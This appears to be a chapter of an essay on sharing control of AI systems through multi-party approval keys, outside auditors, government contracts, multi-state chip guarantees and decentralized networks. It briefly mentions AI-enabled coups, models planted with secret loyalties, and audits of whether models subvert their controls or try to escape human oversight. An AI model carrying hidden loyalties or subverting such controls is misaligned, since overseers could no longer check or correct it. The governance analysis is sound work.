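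## Sharing administrative power with customers, auditors and governments

A chief executive can dismiss an employee who refuses to unseal the spare keys, but can't dismiss a customer, a regulator or a judge. Outsiders are also less likely to share the company's cloud accounts, managers and financial interest in continuing. Both are good reasons to give them some of the keys.

Adding an outsider to the key holders may change nothing, though. Suppose the company with five key holders gives one of its keys to an auditor and still requires any three approvals to restart a model. The chief executive can get all three from the four employees who hold the other keys. Outsiders can block a restart only if they hold at least three of the five keys, or if the rule requires one of the three approvals to come from outside.

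The earlier example assumed a 2% yearly chance that the chief executive presses for a reckless restart and the employees give in. If the company also needs a signature from an outsider who would give in one time in ten, the chance falls to 0.2%. But if that outsider is unreachable 10% of the time, the company can't restart anything during those periods. Appointing two outsiders, either of whom may sign, cuts the time when no signer is reachable to 1% and raises the chance of a reckless restart to 0.38%, which still looks like a good trade.

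### Forethought's plan against coups

In their Forethought report on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar start from the observation that even dictators need people to obey them. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove that check, and the report's proposals are meant to have other people provide it instead.

The proposal would require several people to approve the most dangerous uses. An order to a large group of autonomous weapons would take effect only after several people approved it. Bigger changes of objective would need more approvers, and a court might be able to veto unlawful orders. Inside an AI company, a model could require sign-off from several people before helping with research that might be used to plant a secret loyalty. A flat ban on such research would also stop honest researchers, who do similar work when they study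 how to detect these loyalties.

Where capabilities are too dangerous to publish, several independent recipients, such as auditors, legislators from more than one party, foreign governments and journalists, would get the same level of access as the head of state and the company's executives. They could find out what the executives' model can do and prepare for it, but they couldn't block anything. Equal access helps much less if one side has far more computing power to run the model, as Forethought acknowledges.

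Finally, armed forces should buy AI from several suppliers, so that one supplier with secretly disloyal systems couldn't carry out a coup alone. Buying from three robot makers doesn't solve the common-cause problem if all three design their robots with the same company's AI, because that company might subvert all of them. The makers also need to use AI from different developers.

Rules for AI systems will have unclear cases, and a company could appoint a committee to settle them. Forethought mostly rejects training AI systems to follow the committee's judgement as people follow a court's, because the committee could stage a coup if AI systems everywhere deferred completely to it. Courts don't have that kind of power, because people would stop obeying a supreme court that baselessly claimed the right to govern. Forethought thinks it more promising to have AI systems predict what the committee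 would say if its members were acting in good faith, but admits that this is less well defined.

The warning applies to any approval rule. If five of nine members can decide for the committee, five people are enough to misuse its power, and if perfectly obedient AI systems carried out their orders, nobody further down would be able to refuse. Splitting the approval makes capture harder, but it can't replace the refusals that used to come from the people carrying out orders.

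### Auditors who can see but not block

For the most part, outside auditors can inspect what AI companies do but cannot stop it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports on its own risks several times in 2026, on terms that changed each time.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, persuaded it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on evidence that wasn't public, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic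 was right to leave it out.

In October, Anthropic had the right to veto METR's next review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and say that Anthropic made no redactions. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, but they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic allowed this criticism to be published although it could have blocked it. However, the reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could criticise its argument but couldn't verify what had happened inside the company.

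That changed on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". METR used non-public data and staff interviews to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

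Anthropic's reason is plausible, and the arrangement improves on a report that only the company has checked. But the public still has to trust METR, because outsiders can't check the redacted half of its argument the way anyone can check a proof from a transparency log. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report, which it could do without Anthropic's consent.

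An auditor's findings can matter even when it can't enforce them. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

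Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, its people are too close socially to Anthropic's to count as independent by an accountant's standards, and it has no authority Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't remove its supervisors, whereas Anthropic invited METR in and can presumably ask it to leave. METR's unfavourable findings are decent evidence that it isn't captive, though they don't show that Anthropic couldn't revoke its authority.

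OpenAI's pilot programme for outside assessors shows how much it matters that the company controls their access. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo's team of six has four months to examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors.

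Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) sets out Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the limits of its work essential, and Apollo has already used it. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), by 4 December Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent a definite answer.

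Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported the deadline on 3 December in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline applies only to hiring, so the audits probably won't be finished in January. Each company hires its own auditor, as certificate authorities do.

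Whoever decides which auditors qualify will then be the coordinator. That choice is already political. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. The choice would be easier if auditors had an agreed standard to apply. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that companies don't make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

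An auditor with the final say over every release would be substituting its own judgement for the company's, which is a strong argument against giving it that power. The argument is weaker against letting an auditor pause a model for a few days, since a mistaken pause usually does little harm. An auditor with a key that can stop the model would still need a contract or a law that prevented the company from cancelling the key after its first use.

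### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Contracts can give outsiders administrative power. Forethought thinks contracts between AI companies and governments are an especially promising way to share influence, with each side able to veto particularly dangerous projects. But one side's attempt to set limits can lead to a dispute, as it did between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Anthropic sought assurances that the US government wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials shut a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic was worried about a customer that could use the model however it liked, while the government was worried about a supplier that could still influence the model after the military depended on it.

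In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The two designations rest on different laws, so the second ruling didn't overturn the first. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer wrote in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

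Both fears are reasonable, and they concern different powers. The government worries about who can change or stop the model. A technical split could address much of that worry. The military's servers could run a fixed copy of the weights and accept a new version only if both Anthropic and the Pentagon had signed it. Anthropic then couldn't alter the model in secret, and the Pentagon couldn't remove its safeguards without getting round the servers' checks. Either could also delay an urgent repair, which is a common drawback of requiring everyone's consent.

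Signatures do much less to address Anthropic's fear, which is about how the model is used. A model that sorts a million phone records can't determine whether the people in them are foreign soldiers or American citizens unless somebody gives it truthful information. Somebody outside the server has to judge the use, and the parties would have to agree on who that is.

The case also shows that sharing power by contract doesn't make the two holders equals when one can use the law to punish the other for refusing. Having several suppliers protects the military against one company's refusal, but it weakens the suppliers' position further, because a limit on use holds only if *every* capable supplier insists on it. Anthropic's main protection so far has been a court, which neither party controls.

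### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had more formal power over the company than any auditor or customer, but in November 2023 it could not enforce its decision to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Six directors, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, ran the non-profit that controlled the business. On 17 November the other four dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

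Under OpenAI's rules, four directors' votes were enough to dismiss Altman as chief executive. But Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion, offered jobs to him and any staff who wanted to join him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Altman returned, and three of the four directors left the board. By the smallest-group test, four people could dismiss him, but keeping him dismissed also required the consent of Microsoft or most of the staff.

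A better-prepared board might have done better. The directors gave almost no public explanation, had no lasting replacement ready, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. A board may still be able to remove a popular founder, but the case shows that it needs allies among the people who can stop the company from operating.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the corporation's directors. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation therefore kept the formal power to replace the leadership, but nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards at the start. The restructuring also left investors and staff with a large financial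 interest in the outcome of any future dispute.

The balance of power within AI companies may shift as AI agents take over more of the work. Employees' threat to walk out in 2023 had force because OpenAI couldn't run without them. If agents did most of the research, a walkout would matter less, whether the staff wanted to defend a chief executive or resist one. Practical power would belong to whoever could instruct the agents, so a board that wanted to keep control would need a key that the servers accept as well as authority under the company's bylaws.

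### Chips that several states control

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) proposes building shared control into the chips that train and run AI models. A small "guarantee processor" would check how the chip is used against a set of rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. A tamper-resistant enclosure would protect both the processor and the chip from the chip's owner. The rules would be software and could be changed, but in the version meant for treaties, the chip would accept new rules only if several states signed them.

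This would give governments a threshold that no company could override by changing its own policy. The number of signatures required matters as much as it does inside a company. If five states must all sign and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing a given update, 59% of updates go through, and any one state can block the repair of a security flaw. If four of the five are enough, 92% go through, but four states can impose rules on the fifth. A great power is unlikely to accept being outvoted about the chips in its own data centres.

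In 2025 the complete system existed only as a design. The proposal suggested that engineers could develop it by 2027, with technical plans ranging from modified firmware on existing chips to custom hardware. Remote attestation already supplies part of the system. The enclosure is a much harder problem because it would have to resist a government with physical possession of thousands of chips and plenty of time, whereas the TEE.fail attack cheaply defeated the protection on ordinary servers.

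Chip designers and manufacturers are also potential weak points. Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them. Either company might be able to hide a back door in the chips, or a government could order it to. States could require the design to be published and take apart chips picked at random. If 1% of the chips had a back door that inspectors could recognise, opening 300 would give them a 95% chance of finding one. A subtle flaw in the shared design would be harder to catch, because every chip would have it and none would look unusual. Each state could also supply its own guarantee processor, with the chip running only if all of these processors authorised it, but then any one state could shut down everybody else's data centres.

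The rules would not cover chips already in use or chips that a country makes outside the agreement. The scheme looks better suited to helping states that want an agreement check on each other than to restraining a state that doesn't want one.

### Networks without an owner

Advocates of full decentralization would rather not have a few companies or governments in charge. Ben Goertzel, who leads the decentralized AI project SingularityNET, argues that central control is much more dangerous than an open network. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, he addresses the objection that somebody could copy part of such a network, remove its beneficial goals and use it for harm.

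Goertzel's answer uses the secret sharing described earlier. The network's knowledge would be spread over many computers (nodes), which would do most of its reasoning in the ordinary way. The controller, the valuable part, chooses the next step of reasoning and would exist only as shares on different nodes. To use it, enough nodes would carry out a joint calculation, as in threshold signing, that reveals only the next step. A thief who copied one node would not get a working controller. Riskier tasks would need a larger group of nodes. A question that touched on biology, chemistry and security might require a set number of nodes from each field, as well as a governance group.

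The scheme is an early proposal, and Goertzel acknowledges its gaps. An authorised group can still misuse the system. An attacker could watch the network's answers long enough to train an imitation, and a single carelessly written log file could expose the controller. The protection would also be weak at first, before the network had learned much worth protecting. If anyone can add nodes, one person could create enough of them to fake a majority, so a coordinator would have to verify who is behind each node. Goertzel also lists working human governance as still missing, which is a large omission in a plan for sharing power.

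Critics expect divided control to become concentrated again. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* criticises a different idea, that affected communities should own and run small AI models, but several of its objections also apply here. The people who turn up to govern are rarely typical of those affected, so an organised minority can take over. Somebody also has to pay for the computers, set common standards and settle disputes. Computing power has already become concentrated in Bitcoin, the best-known network without an owner. In June 2014 one group of its operators, GHash.io, briefly supplied more than half of the network's computing power, even though anyone was free to join.

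Others fear that nobody could stop such a network. That depends partly on the threshold, which is the number of nodes needed to run the controller. If the threshold is 100 of 1,000 nodes, 901 have to switch off to halt the controller. If it is 901, any 100 can halt it, and a thief has to capture 901. A high threshold therefore makes the controller easier to halt and harder to steal, but it also causes frequent breakdowns. Even then, operators who disliked being halted could start a new network with a lower threshold, because they run the software.

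In 2016, a thief took about 3.6 million ether from an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain. Ethereum's developers wrote new software that reversed the theft, and most operators installed it. The episode supports two criticisms of decentralization, that a small group can still hold the power and that nobody can shut the system down. A few developers had in effect decided what happened to the money, yet the operators who disagreed kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic, which nobody has been able to switch off. Two surviving versions of a currency are a nuisance, but a dangerous AI system would remain dangerous if some operators kept one version running.

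Cosmos Institute prefers many overlapping authorities with limited powers. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify practices that use an unsafe model, an insurer could charge them more, and a hospital's purchasing officer could decline to buy it. AI companies would have to satisfy all of these bodies, so capturing one regulator wouldn't be enough. Most of the bodies already exist, which is a considerable advantage over the chips and the networks. However, they only have power over the sale and use of models, and Cosmos Institute concedes that even a large number of them can't undo the concentration of frontier development in a few companies. A hospital can protect its own patients by turning a model down, but the developer can still run that model in its own data centre.
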